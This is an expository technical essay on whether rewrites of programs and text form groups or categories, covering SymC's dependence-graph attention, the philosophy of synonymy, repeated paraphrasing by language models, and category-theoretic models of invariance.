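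Even when the rewrites form a true group, a standard transformer may have trouble respecting the symmetry. If a program writes out a 9 × 9 board row by row, the cell to the right of another comes 1 place later and the cell below it 9 places later. A quarter turn makes horizontal neighbours vertical, so an attention head that respects the symmetry has to treat offsets of 1 and 9 alike. Hong and colleagues prove that all such constraints together reduce the 161 possible offsets to three kinds: zero, odd, and even but not zero. The head can then use position only to tell whether two cells are the same cell and, if not, whether they would have the same colour on a chessboard. Ordinary rotary encodings don't meet this condition, although a whole network may still learn to behave symmetrically.

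### What SymC guarantees

SymC, the network in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, gets a group for code by keeping only some of the valid reorderings of statements. It uses a dependence graph, with one node for each statement and an arrow from i to j if j has to come after i, for example because j reads a value that i writes. An automorphism of the graph is a permutation of the nodes that sends every arrow to an arrow. The automorphisms of a finite graph form a group because applying two of them one after another preserves the arrows, and so does undoing one. Applying an automorphism to a valid order also gives a valid order.

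For example, in "x = 2; y = x + 1; z = x + 5", an arrow goes from the first statement to each of the others. Swapping the last two statements preserves both arrows, so the group has two elements, this swap and the identity.

Ordinary self-attention is equivariant to every permutation, including those that would break the program. SymC therefore adds a matrix D to the attention scores Z, making the weights softmax(Z + D). To fill in D for statements i and j, SymC finds their lowest common ancestor in the graph and measures the longest path from it to each statement. Half of the attention heads use the distance to i, and the other half use the distance to j. In the example, the last two statements have the first as their common ancestor, and each is one step away from it.

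Shuffling the statements turns Z into PZPᵀ. If the permutation leaves D unchanged, so that D = PDPᵀ, then

PZPᵀ + D = P(Z + D)Pᵀ,

and the rest of the equivariance proof for plain attention goes through. Automorphisms do leave D unchanged, because they preserve the lengths of paths. For tasks with one answer per function, a last step averages over the whole program, and this makes the prediction invariant.

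The main test was to predict a Java function's name from its body, before and after a reordering that didn't change what the function does. The F1 score, out of 100, measures the overlap between the words in the predicted name and the real one.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0% |
| WizardCoder | 33.9 | 34.6 | 14% |
| CodeLlama | 31.7 | 31.4 | 18% |
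| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 43% |
| code2seq | 25.5 | 24.7 | 61% |
| GGNN | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7% |

GPT-4's average score barely moved even though 43% of its predictions changed, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Apart from SymC, GGNN changed the fewest predictions, but it was almost always wrong. On the yes-or-no task of deciding whether a function contains a bug, SymC again changed none of its predictions, while the other models changed between 1.3% and 13.5% of theirs. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

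The guarantee is narrower than these results suggest. In the program with statements a, b and c, the only arrow runs from a to b. An automorphism must send this arrow to itself, so it leaves a and b in place, and therefore c as well. The group therefore contains only the identity, and the theorem doesn't cover moving c, although c can safely go in any of three places. Likewise, a program with two independent chains, a → b and c → d, has six valid orders but only two automorphisms.

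The network is probably invariant to more reorderings than its theorem guarantees. If the analysis program builds a new graph for the reordered code, the rows and columns of D are permuted along with c. The new matrix is PDPᵀ, the sum of the two matrices is again P(Z + D)Pᵀ, and the prediction stays the same. SymC's position numbers restart in every statement, so nothing else in the input records the position of c. In that case, the invariance comes from describing the program in a way that ignores irrelevant order, which is closer to canonicalization than to the automorphism group.

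The paper also claims that adding arrows to a graph can only enlarge its automorphism group. SymC relies on this claim because the exact graph takes too long to compute, so it uses a conservative substitute with extra arrows, for instance between any two statements that access memory. A graph with three nodes, a, b and c, is a counterexample. With no arrows, all six permutations are automorphisms. Adding an arrow from a to b leaves only the identity. Adding another from a to c allows b and c to be swapped, so the group grows to two elements.

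The extra arrows never make an invalid order look valid, but they can exclude real symmetries from the guarantee. If a program has three independent statements and two of them access memory, the theorem covers one ordering instead of six. The paper acknowledges that its cautious analysis may miss symmetries.

SymC was less reliable on rewrites outside its group. One test used rewrites chosen to mislead a different model, such as renaming variables, inserting code that does nothing, and unrolling loops. SymC changed 26% of its predictions, compared with 47% to 51% for three other models.

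### Rewrites without an undo

Some rewrites preserve the meaning of every program but have no inverse. For example, a compiler that deletes unused variables turns both "x = 2; u = 5" and "x = 2; u = 9" into "x = 2", so the original program can't be recovered from the result. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* suggests describing such rewrites with a semigroup, which has an associative composition rule but needn't have inverses. The original and shortened programs are still equivalent in both directions, even though the deletion can't be reversed.

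In formal mathematics, a legitimate rewrite can lose part of a statement's meaning. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) studies Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean users build proofs from commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. A tactic may weaken the assumption x > 1 to x > 0. A proof that needs only x > 0 also works when x > 1, but the reverse is not always true. For example, x² > x follows from x > 1 but not from x > 0. The paper therefore counts two statements as equivalent only if tactics lead from each one to the other.

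A further problem is that no procedure can recognise every pair of equivalent programs. This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. To see why, let P be any program that needs no input. Let Q be a program that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and prints 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't. Let R be a program that always prints 0. Q and R are equivalent exactly when P never finishes. A procedure that recognised every equivalent pair could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

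The same argument rules out a complete list of rewrite rules. If some list of safe rules connected every pair of equivalent programs, we could run P while searching for a chain of rules from Q to R. Either P would finish or the search would succeed, so we would always find out whether P finishes. Any list of provably safe rules, such as exchanging independent statements, therefore fails to connect some pairs of equivalent programs.

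*Auto-SPT* (2025), a paper on generating code rewrites automatically, describes a common substitute, which is to run both programs on test inputs and compare the outputs. Tests can miss differences. For instance, programs that compute x² and x⁴ agree on −1, 0 and 1 but not on 2.

Equivalent programs have a group of symmetries, the lookup-table group, even though Rice's theorem means that nobody can write out the whole table.

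### The argument against a group of paraphrases

For ordinary language, the case against a group runs as follows:

1. If paraphrases formed a group, every paraphrase would have an undo, and every chain of paraphrases would itself be a paraphrase.
2. Some of the rewrites that people accept as paraphrases have no undo.
3. Two different wordings rarely, if ever, mean exactly the same thing, so in practice a paraphrase is a text with nearly the same meaning.
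4. A chain of texts, each with nearly the same meaning as the last, can end far from where it began.
5. Therefore, paraphrases don't form a group.

Premise 1 is the definition of a group. The conclusion follows from premise 2 alone, and also from premises 3 and 4 together.

Summaries are the clearest support for premise 2, because nobody can reconstruct a long report from its summary. Smaller losses of information can't be undone either. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick", which are close to equivalent in many conversations. Someone who reads only the second sentence can't recover the breed. A defender of the claim that rewrites form a group can reply that these rewrites drop information, so they aren't strict paraphrases. But then the group contains only rewrites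 that preserve meaning exactly, and the defense works only if such rewrites exist.

Simple substitution rules don't supply them, because whether a rule such as "replace 'club' with 'nightclub'" is correct depends on the text, much as "swap" depended on the program. Wahle points out that "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club isn't, say, a sports club. Similarly, "He kicked the bucket" means "He died" only as an idiom.

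Philosophers have looked for stricter synonyms and tested them by swapping one for another in reports of what people believe. The logician Gottlob Frege considered the three lines that join a triangle's corners to the midpoints of the opposite sides. These lines, a, b and c, meet at one point, so "the intersection of a and b" and "the intersection of b and c" name the same point. A student may believe that a certain dot is the intersection of a and b without believing that it is the intersection of b and c. Frege explained this by saying that the two phrases present the point in different ways. The example shows that two phrases can name the same thing and still differ in meaning, but it doesn't show that swapping true synonyms can change whether a belief report is true.

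Benson Mates argued in 1950 that even the best synonyms do. Take "a fortnight" and "fourteen days", and compare two sentences:

- Nobody doubts that whoever believes the trip lasts a fortnight believes the trip lasts a fortnight.
- Nobody doubts that whoever believes the trip lasts a fortnight believes the trip lasts fourteen days.

The first sentence seems true, but the second is false if even one person has such a doubt. In that case, exchanging the synonyms turns a true sentence into a false one. The same method works for any two different expressions.

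Saul Kripke's "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979) gives a reason not to conclude too much from this. Pierre, who grew up in France, accepts the sentence "Londres est jolie" because of what he has heard about the city. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and accepts "London is not pretty" without realising that London is Londres. If people believe the sentences they sincerely accept, and if the ordinary translation of the French sentence is right, then Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't, though he has made no error of logic. Kripke derives this puzzle without swapping synonyms within a language. Since belief reports lead to puzzles even without such swaps, they are poor evidence that two expressions differ in meaning.

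A prompt may ask whether Lena believes that the trip lasts a fortnight, and rewording the part after "believes" may change the right answer. So even a group of rewrites built from perfect synonyms would have to leave such passages unchanged.

Goodman (1949), in *On Likeness of Meaning*, went further and denied that any two words have exactly the same meaning. "Centaur" and "unicorn" apply to the same things, since neither applies to anything, but they differ in meaning. Goodman explained this difference by their compounds, since a picture of a centaur is not a picture of a unicorn. On this view, two words have the same meaning only if all their compounds also apply to the same things. No pair passes this test. For instance, the phrase "a rabbit that is not a bunny" counts as a description of a rabbit but not of a bunny.

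One objection is that Goodman's account would make English impossible to learn. He treated "unicorn-picture" as a single label whose meaning doesn't come from its parts, so speakers would seemingly have to learn endlessly many such labels one at a time. His test also sets a very demanding standard. It supports the claim that exact synonymy is rare, but it counts differences that hardly any request depends on.

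In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) note that the logical definition of a paraphrase requires strict equivalence, while linguists usually accept approximate equivalence. They call approximate paraphrases "quasi-paraphrases", list 25 operations that produce them, and check the list against samples from two collections of paraphrases. They concede that approximate equivalence is hard to define.

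### How small differences add up

Approximate sameness isn't transitive. Suppose we could measure the difference in meaning between two texts, and we counted them as paraphrases if it was at most 0.2. A rewrite that changes the meaning by 0.05 is within that tolerance, but five such rewrites in a row can change it by 0.25, which is too much.

The same thing happens if we start with "The soup is scalding" and change "scalding" to "very hot", then "hot", "fairly hot", "warm" and finally "lukewarm". Each sentence would pass as a loose paraphrase of the one before, but nobody would accept the last as a paraphrase of the first.

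The orbits of a group cannot behave like this. If y = gx and z = hy, then z = (hg)x, so any text we can reach in two steps we can also reach in one. The orbits divide the texts into separate sets, and any two texts in the same set are fully equivalent.

Exact invariance would require a model to give the same answer to any two texts that count as paraphrases, and therefore to all six sentences about the soup. Asked whether the soup will burn your tongue, the model would have to give the same answer for scalding and lukewarm soup, which is absurd. If chains of small changes connect every text to every other, only a model that always gives the same answer can meet the requirement.

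Lowering the tolerance to zero avoids this, but leaves only exact synonyms. Another option is to sort texts into fixed bins, for example by counting soup above 60 °C as hot. Being in the same bin is transitive, so a group of rewrites can keep every text in its bin. But then soup at 59.9 °C and soup at 60.1 °C fall into different bins, although their temperatures are almost the same. Sorting points in the plane caused the same kind of jump. A less drastic fix is to give each rewrite a number for how much it changes the meaning, and to add up these numbers along a chain.

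Five steps of 0.05 don't have to add up to 0.25, because some of them may cancel. The definition allows drift but doesn't guarantee it, so experiments are needed to find out whether repeated paraphrasing causes it.

### Paraphrasing the paraphrase

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight language models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences. Each model then paraphrased its own paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two versions, so each text closely resembled the one from two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means that texts two rounds apart are always identical, GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama-3-70B 0.60. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched among four models or varied the prompt from round to round.

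Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to paraphrasing being invertible, since a text is a paraphrase of its own paraphrases. Their measurements suggest that the process becomes reversible only after the text has moved away from the human-written sentence. They calculated how well a model could predict each text from the one that came after it. The earlier text was hard to recover at first, but within a few rounds going back was almost as easy as going forward.

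*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) gives two small examples of this. In both, the model always chose the most likely next token, so a given sentence always led to the same paraphrase. Qwen2.5-7B turned "We begin with a prologue" into "We start with a prologue" and then back again, so on these two sentences its paraphrasing is its own inverse. Llama-3.1-8B turned the same original sentence into "The story commences with a prologue", then into "The narrative begins with a prologue", and then kept alternating between those two. Both the original and "The narrative begins with a prologue" led to "The story commences with a prologue", so this paraphrasing rule has no inverse.

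When a deterministic model repeatedly rewrites its own output and the outputs have limited length, the rewrites must eventually cycle. There are only finitely many possible texts, so one must recur, and everything after it then repeats. The rewrite rule is invertible on this cycle, even if earlier steps destroyed information. The experiments also show that the cycles are short and that models reach them quickly.

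With random sampling, repeated rewriting can keep producing new sentences for hundreds of rounds. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds at a temperature of 0.7, starting from 150 sentences in each of three collections. In the last 50 rounds, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one sentence new to that chain, and only 5% to 11% had settled into three or fewer forms. This is compatible with the 2025 result because Geng and colleagues counted any difference in the text as new, while Wang and colleagues measured how similar the texts were. Wang and colleagues also kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which removes much of the randomness.

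The evidence on whether repeated rewriting preserves meaning is mixed. In the 2025 experiments, models with stronger cycles tended to preserve meaning better, so a long chain of rewrites doesn't always drift from the original meaning. But Geng and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated processing distorted information even when the prompts asked the model to preserve it. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes research in which such loops converged, oscillated or spread out, depending on the prompt, and notes that repeated paraphrasing may make meanings contract. If texts with different meanings are rewritten into the same text, no later step can separate them.

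These experiments show that what a model does when asked to "paraphrase this" is not an element of a group. A sentence can still mean the same as its paraphrase even if the model never reproduces the original from the paraphrase.

### Sameness for a particular task

The best reply to the argument against a group is that users only need two prompts to have the same correct answer, even if their meanings differ in other respects. Call two prompts x and x′ equivalent for a task if y*(x) = y*(x′), where y* gives the correct answer. This relation is transitive because equality is, so small differences can't add up to a different correct answer. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are equivalent if the task is to say whether the speaker's pet is well, but not if the task is to name its breed. Likewise, all six sentences about the soup are equivalent if the task is to name the dish they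 describe.

With this definition, a quasi-paraphrase can be an exact symmetry of a task, so premise 3 is no longer an obstacle. Neither is premise 2. A report may be impossible to recover from its summary, but an invertible map can still swap the two and leave all other texts unchanged. All the invertible maps that preserve the right answer form a group.

Defining sameness by the task makes the rewrites a group again, but it is the lookup-table group, with the same drawback. Unlike with rotations or reordered options, we generally can't tell that a rewording is harmless without knowing which details the answer depends on, and sometimes the answer itself.

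Sometimes we can check that a rewrite preserves the answers without working them out. Tahmasebi and Weber, for example, used a model to confirm that each paraphrase of a graph kept the same edges, and two descriptions with the same edges have the same answer to every question about the graph. The check is only as reliable as the model that extracts the edges, and few requests come with a similar list of facts that determines the answer. A request like "Write an apology to my neighbour" doesn't have a single right answer to preserve. Many replies would do, and asking for a "sincere apology" instead would make some of them slightly better and others slightly worse. Sameness is then again a matter of degree, and small changes to the request can add up.

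## Rewrites as arrows in a category

The safe reorderings of a program don't form a group, because a move that is safe in one ordering can break the program in another. Category theory avoids this problem by treating a rewrite as an arrow from one particular text to another. "Swap the last two statements" then becomes several arrows, one for each program in which the swap is safe. Arrows don't have to be reversible, so categories can also describe summaries and other rewrites that lose information.

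### From groups to groupoids

A category consists of objects and arrows. Each arrow u: x → y starts at an object x and ends at an object y, and the arrows meet three conditions:

- Composition: if u: x → y and v: y → z are arrows, so is vu: x → z, which means "first u, then v".
- Associativity: (wv)u = w(vu).
- Identity: each object x has a do-nothing arrow id_x, and composing it with another arrow changes nothing.

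Two arrows compose only if the second starts where the first ends. A groupoid is a category in which every arrow u: x → y has an inverse u⁻¹: y → x, with u⁻¹u = id_x and uu⁻¹ = id_y.

A group is a groupoid with one object. Every arrow starts and ends at that object, so any two arrows compose. The conditions on arrows then become the four group conditions of closure, associativity, identity and inverses.

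The three-statement program (a is "x = 2", b is "y = x + 1" and c is "z = 4") gives a groupoid with three objects, the valid orders abc, acb and cab. It has nine arrows, one from each order to every order, including itself.

| From | To abc | To acb | To cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | do nothing | swap the last two | move the last to the front |
| acb | swap the last two | do nothing | swap the first two |
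| cab | move the first to the end | swap the first two | do nothing |

Three positions can be rearranged in six ways, so the three valid starting orders give 18 combinations of a starting order and a rearrangement. The table lists the nine that end in a valid order. Swapping the last two statements is an arrow from abc and from acb, but not from cab, because it would produce the invalid order cba. Swapping the first and last statements is never an arrow, because it always puts b before a.

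The earlier counterexample to closure, rotating abc to cab and then swapping the last two statements, doesn't arise in the groupoid because no arrow for that swap starts at cab. Two arrows always compose when the first ends where the second starts. For example, rotating abc to cab and then swapping the first two statements gives acb, and the composite is the table's arrow from abc to acb.

*Groupoids* (Weinstein, 1996) describes this construction in general. Given a group that acts on a set, each pair of a group element and a starting point defines an arrow. Restricting the construction to the subset of interest keeps only the arrows that start and end there. The six orders of three statements have 36 arrows, nine of which start and end at valid orders.

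Weinstein's example is a bathroom floor with rectangular tiles. An infinite tiling has infinitely many symmetries, but a finite rectangular floor has only four, even though its pattern repeats. The groupoid has an arrow between any two points that are in matching places in the pattern. Likewise, the groupoid of the three programs includes every valid way to move c, which SymC's automorphism group misses.

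### Equivariance as naturality

A functor F from one category to another sends each object x to an object F(x) and each arrow u: x → y to an arrow F(u): F(x) → F(y). It preserves identities and composition, so F(id_x) = id_{F(x)} and F(vu) = F(v)F(u). A common target is the category of sets and functions. A functor from texts to this category assigns each text a set of possible data or answers, and assigns each rewrite a function from the original text's set to the rewritten text's set.

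Let X and Y be two functors from the same category to sets. A natural transformation from X to Y is a family of functions α_x: X(x) → Y(x), one for each object, such that

Y(u) α_x = α_y X(u)

for every arrow u: x → y. On the left, we apply α and then carry the result along the rewrite. On the right, we carry the input along the rewrite first and then apply α. The condition that the two results agree is called naturality.

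For a group, naturality is exactly equivariance. The category has one object, so the functor X picks out one set and assigns to each group element g a function X(g) from that set to itself. The functor conditions become ex = x and (gh)x = g(hx), which define a group action. The same holds for Y. A natural transformation has only one function, f, and its condition is Y(g)f = fX(g) for every g. Applied to an input x, this gives

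f(gx) = g f(x).

With more than one object, the family can have a different function for each object. Suppose a prompt shows one of the three programs and asks which line sets z. Let Y(p) be the line numbers of program p. The prompt has no other data, so X(p) has one element and α_p picks an answer. The arrow from abc to cab sends line 1 to 2, line 2 to 3 and line 3 to 1. The right answer is 3 for abc and 1 for cab, as naturality requires, and 2 for acb. If the prompt asks for the final value of y instead, the arrows don't change the answer, and naturality requires the same answer for all three programs.

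Testing two of the nine arrows is enough. If a model's answers match along abc → acb and abc → cab, they match along the other seven, because each of those is an identity or comes from the first two by composition and inversion.

### Rewrites that run one way

"My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", because the second sentence is true whenever the first is. We can draw an arrow from the first sentence to the second but not back. Every sentence entails itself, and entailments compose, so sentences and entailments form a category.

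Exact invariance along this arrow would be a mistake, because a model asked whether the pet is a chihuahua should answer "yes" given the first sentence and "can't tell" given the second. Instead, any definite answer that follows from the second sentence must also follow from the first, but the converse need not hold. For example, a model that concludes from the second sentence that the dog is sick must conclude the same from the first.

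A similar condition applies to probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability a model gives to the sentence x being true. If x entails y, then P(x) ≤ P(y). A model that gives "My chihuahua is sick" a probability of 0.3 and "My dog is sick" a probability of 0.2 is inconsistent, and we can see this without knowing whether either sentence is true. The numbers from 0 to 1, with an arrow from p to q whenever p ≤ q, form a category too, and the condition makes P a functor.

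The condition on answers applies only to what strictly follows from a text. "Tweety is a penguin" entails "Tweety is a bird". But a reader told only that Tweety is a bird would sensibly guess that it can fly, while a reader told that it is a penguin would guess that it can't. Most everyday questions call for guesses like this, so entailment constrains a model's answers less than it might seem to.

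Summaries can satisfy the naturality equation itself. Suppose a report lists sales for each month and a summary gives the total for each quarter. Converting the monthly figures to dollars and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then converting the total. Rounding to the nearest thousand can break the equation. If sales were 400 in each month of a quarter, rounding first gives 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, but adding first gives 1,200, which rounds to 1,000. Both results are correct for the order of steps used, so a system that satisfies the equation here must get some of the rounding wrong.

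Without inverses, averaging over the arrows that leave a text does not always make a model invariant. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 when given a report and 0.5 when given its summary. If the only arrows leaving the report are its identity and the arrow to the summary, the report's average is 0.7. If only the identity leaves the summary, the summary's average is 0.5. In a groupoid, composing with an arrow from x to y pairs each arrow leaving y with one leaving x that has the same target, so the two averages contain the same terms.

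### Arrows with costs

A category of loose paraphrases still allows drift, because a chain of paraphrases can compose into a single arrow from "scalding" soup to "lukewarm" soup. We can measure the drift by giving each arrow a weight for how much it changes the meaning.

Lawvere (1973), in *Metric Spaces, Generalized Logic, and Closed Categories*, showed that distances obey laws like those of a category. Let d(x, y) be the cost of turning x into y, a number from 0 to infinity. The laws are

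d(x, x) = 0 and d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

The first law corresponds to the identity arrow, since doing nothing covers zero distance. The second, the triangle inequality, corresponds to composition. One way to get from x to z is through y, so the shortest distance from x to z can't be more than the length of that route.

Lawvere dropped three of the usual rules for distances, and each omission is useful for text. Two different texts can be at distance 0, for example when a rewording doesn't affect the task. A distance can be infinite if no allowed rewrite leads from one text to the other. And d(x, y) can differ from d(y, x). Avery (2014), in an exposition of Lawvere's paper, compares this asymmetry to the difference in effort between walking up and down a hill. Similarly, summarizing a report may take little effort even if recovering the report from the summary is impossible.

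We can build such a distance by giving each basic rewrite a nonnegative weight and letting d(x, y) be the lowest total weight of any chain of rewrites from x to y. If changing "scalding" directly to "hot" has weight 0.12, but going through "very hot" takes two rewrites of weight 0.05 each, the distance is at most 0.10. The triangle inequality holds because joining a chain from x to y with a chain from y to z gives a chain from x to z.

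Invariance then becomes a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast outputs can change. Let D measure the distance between two outputs. A model f is Lipschitz with constant L if

D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L d(x, y)

for all texts x and y. In Lawvere's setting, functors are the maps that satisfy this with L = 1, and other values of L amount to rescaling the costs. If d(x, y) = 0, the outputs have to be identical, so exact invariance is the special case of free rewrites.

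Take a chain of five rewrites from x₀ to x₅ that cost 0.05 each, and let L = 2. The total cost is at most 0.25. Each step can change the output by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so

D(f(x₀), f(x₅)) ≤ 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Suppose the output is the probability of "yes", D is the difference between two probabilities, and each basic rewrite changes the output by at most 0.1. If the model starts at 0.9, the probability is at least 0.6 after three rewrites, so "yes" is still the more likely answer. After four rewrites it could be as low as 0.5, and after five as low as 0.4, so "yes" is no longer guaranteed to be more likely. Because this argument uses only the limit on each step, there is no need to test chains of rewrites once the limit has been established for every basic rewrite of every text, but checking it on a sample of texts isn't enough.

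A smaller L gives a stronger guarantee but can force wrong answers. Suppose the right probability that the soup will burn your tongue is 0.95 for scalding soup and 0.05 for lukewarm soup, and the five steps between them have weight 0.05 each. The probabilities differ by 0.9, so a correct model needs L to be at least 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. A model with L = 2 is off by at least 0.2 on one of the two soups. But L = 3.6 would allow a harmless rewording of weight 0.05 to change the probability by up to 0.18. The remedy is to give more weight to rewrites that matter to the question, which requires a different set of weights for each task.

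Costs can also express approximate entailment. Lawvere treats a true statement of the form "x leads to y" as a cost of zero, and a false one as an infinite cost. If D counts only decreases in probability, the Lipschitz condition becomes

P(x) − P(y) ≤ L d(x, y).

If x entails y exactly, then d(x, y) = 0, which again gives P(x) ≤ P(y). If x almost entails y, with d(x, y) = 0.05 and L = 1, then P(y) can be at most 0.05 lower than P(x).

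### Theories that replace groups with categories

*Natural Graph Networks* (de Haan, Cohen and Welling, 2020) uses naturality to build neural networks for graphs. The objects are graphs with numbered nodes, and the arrows are renumberings that turn one graph into another. A layer can use a different map K_G for each graph G, as long as the maps satisfy naturality along every renumbering. Choosing K_G for one graph therefore fixes the map for every renumbered copy of it. Renumberings that turn G into itself also restrict the choice of K_G.

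On graphs with three nodes, for example, an ordinary permutation-equivariant layer that turns one number per node into another has two free weights, whatever the graph. In a natural network, the path 1–2–3 has its own layer, with five free weights, because the layer only has to respect the exchange of the two ends. A triangle has a separate layer with two free weights, because all six permutations of the nodes preserve the triangle. Altogether, the eight possible graphs on three numbered nodes share 14 free weights, compared with 72 without any constraint.

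De Haan and colleagues prove that a layer that passes messages between neighbouring nodes meets the condition for the whole graph if it meets a similar condition on each neighbourhood. In a test with handwritten digits projected onto a 20-sided solid, their network scored 98.82% whether or not the solid was turned, while a simpler graph network scored 96.17%. They also tested their network on seven collections of molecules and social networks, but not on text. It ranked first on one collection and second on four.

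De Haan and colleagues met a difficulty that would probably be worse for text. Irregular graphs have few matching neighbourhoods, so naturality forces little weight sharing, and the network has little basis for generalising from one part of a graph to another. They addressed this by using a second network to compute the messages from the local graph. In text, no arrow connects two unrelated prompts, so a model could satisfy naturality while learning nothing from one that helps with the other.

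Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, propose a broader theory called categorical deep learning. They want one mathematical language for both the constraints a network should satisfy and the operations that carry it out. They recover group equivariance as a special case, and then apply the same idea to structures such as lists and trees. For a function f on lists, the condition is

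f(empty list) = r₀ and f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)),

where h is the first item and t is the rest of the list. If r₀ = 0 and r₁ is addition, f computes the total. Putting a 2 at the front of the list adds 2 to the total, so a known change to the input produces a known change in the output, as in equivariance. But the change makes a longer list, so it isn't a symmetry of the list. A recurrent network has this form, with a learned r₁ that updates the network's state for each item.

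The theory also gives formal conditions for sharing weights between copies of a component, and it allows conditions that hold in only one direction, like P(x) ≤ P(y). Gavranović and colleagues present the theory in a position paper and report no experiments. They note that their results depend on choosing the right category, just as earlier results depended on choosing the right group. Their examples cover how a network processes a list or a tree and don't address which sentences mean the same thing.

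*Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, 2025) defines category-equivariant networks, whose layers are all natural transformations. When the category has finitely many arrows, a basic layer takes the data at an object, transports it back along every arrow into that object, multiplies each result by a weight matrix for that arrow, and adds the products. The matrices must satisfy a naturality condition, which generalises the weight sharing in convolution.

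Maruyama's main result is a universal approximation theorem. Choose any continuous natural transformation, any tolerance ε > 0, finitely many objects, and a compact set of inputs for each (in ordinary finite-dimensional spaces, a closed and bounded set). The theorem says that some category-equivariant network is within ε of the chosen transformation on all these inputs. Besides some technical conditions, it assumes that:

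- a layer can focus on a single arrow, or come as close to doing so as desired;
- the data transported along the arrows are enough to tell different inputs apart;
- a natural layer can combine outputs computed separately for each arrow into one natural output.

Averaging provides the third condition in a finite groupoid, but the condition needs a separate argument when arrows lack inverses. The theorem shows that networks required to be natural can still approximate any natural function. It doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether training will find it.

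Maruyama lists logical entailment among the possible kinds of arrow, but the first experiments were on recognising human activities from motion sensor data. In *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* (not the textbook chapter of the same name), Maruyama (2026) proves a related theorem for data arranged in a partial order, such as the nodes and edges of a graph. The symmetries in that theorem come from a finite group, so they are all invertible. The order only determines which parts of the data exchange information.

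The 2026 paper also reports a test with five sensors per person, each with its own orientation. The data came from 18 people, three of them in the test set. The category had invertible arrows for rotating sensors and one-way arrows for merging them, such as those on the left and right arms. The category-equivariant network reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for a transformer. But the network uses the sensors' relative rotations to put all the data in one frame of reference, which removes much of the difficulty. The accuracy was also measured with the five sensors kept separate, so it doesn't show that the one-way arrows helped. Neither paper reports an experiment on text.

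### What calling a rewrite an arrow commits one to

Treating rewrites as arrows in a category requires identities and composition. Identities are harmless, but composition rules out loose paraphrases, because small changes in meaning can add up over a chain of rewrites. To allow them, the arrows need weights that measure the change in meaning, or an exact relation, such as having the same right answer, must replace "same meaning".

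We must also decide when two routes between the same texts count as the same arrow. The simplest rule is that they always do, as in the groupoid of three programs. The choice matters for a faulty multiple-choice question whose options are "A. Mercury" and "B. Mercury". Swapping the options leaves the text unchanged but moves the option at A to B. If the swap counts as the identity, it can't exchange the letters in the answer, because a functor sends identities to identities. If it counts as a separate arrow, naturality requires the answer to stay the same when A and B are exchanged, so the model can't choose a single letter and must give A and B equal probabilities. Weinstein points out more generally that a groupoid records the different ways in which two things are equivalent, as well as the fact that they are.

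All three theories assume that the designer already has a category, so the designer has to supply the arrows. For programs, analyzing which statements depend on which can give many of them without running the code. For ordinary requests, drawing an arrow between every two prompts with the same right answer gives a groupoid, but it has the same drawback as the lookup-table group. Categories solve the problems of closure and missing inverses, but the designer still has to decide whether "Which planet orbits nearest the Sun?" and "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" mean the same thing.

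## Categories of text built from language models

A language model assigns a probability to every continuation of a prompt. Several proposals build a category of texts by using these probabilities as arrows, rather than defining the arrows by hand. For such a category to be useful for invariance, two phrasings of the same request must be isomorphic, meaning that arrows run both ways between them and undo each other, or at least close together.

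### Texts joined by extension probabilities

Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An Enriched Category Theory of Language*, take texts as objects and label the arrow from x to y with π(y | x), the probability that y extends x. Their illustrative values are 0.02 from "red" to "red firetruck", 0.00001 from "red" to "red idea", and 0 from "red" to "blue sky", which doesn't contain "red". A category whose arrows carry numbers like this is said to be enriched over the interval from 0 to 1. The numbers must satisfy

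π(x | x) = 1 and π(y | x) π(z | y) ≤ π(z | x),

which correspond to identity and composition.

These arrows represent extensions, which add words to a text, whereas a rewrite replaces the text with another that may mean the same. A high value of π(y | x) means that y is a likely extension of x, which is no evidence that x and y have the same meaning.

The table shows four texts with invented probabilities. The entry in row x and column y is π(y | x).

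| | Darwin | Darwin wrote | Darwin authored | Darwin wrote books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Darwin wrote | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Darwin authored | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Darwin wrote books | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model continues "Darwin" with "wrote" with probability 0.2, and "Darwin wrote" with "books" with probability 0.1, so the top right entry is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Composition requires only an inequality because some intermediate texts cannot be continued to the final text. For example, "Darwin wrote books" does not begin with "Darwin authored", so going through "Darwin authored" gives 0.01 × 0 = 0, which is less than 0.02.

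Bradley and colleagues propose that the meaning of a text is its whole row in a table that covers every text. *Language, Statistics, & Category Theory, Part 1*, a post on Bradley's blog Math3ma, gives two motivations. One is the linguist John Firth's remark that "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The other is the Yoneda lemma, a basic theorem of category theory, which implies that an object's arrows to all other objects determine it up to isomorphism.

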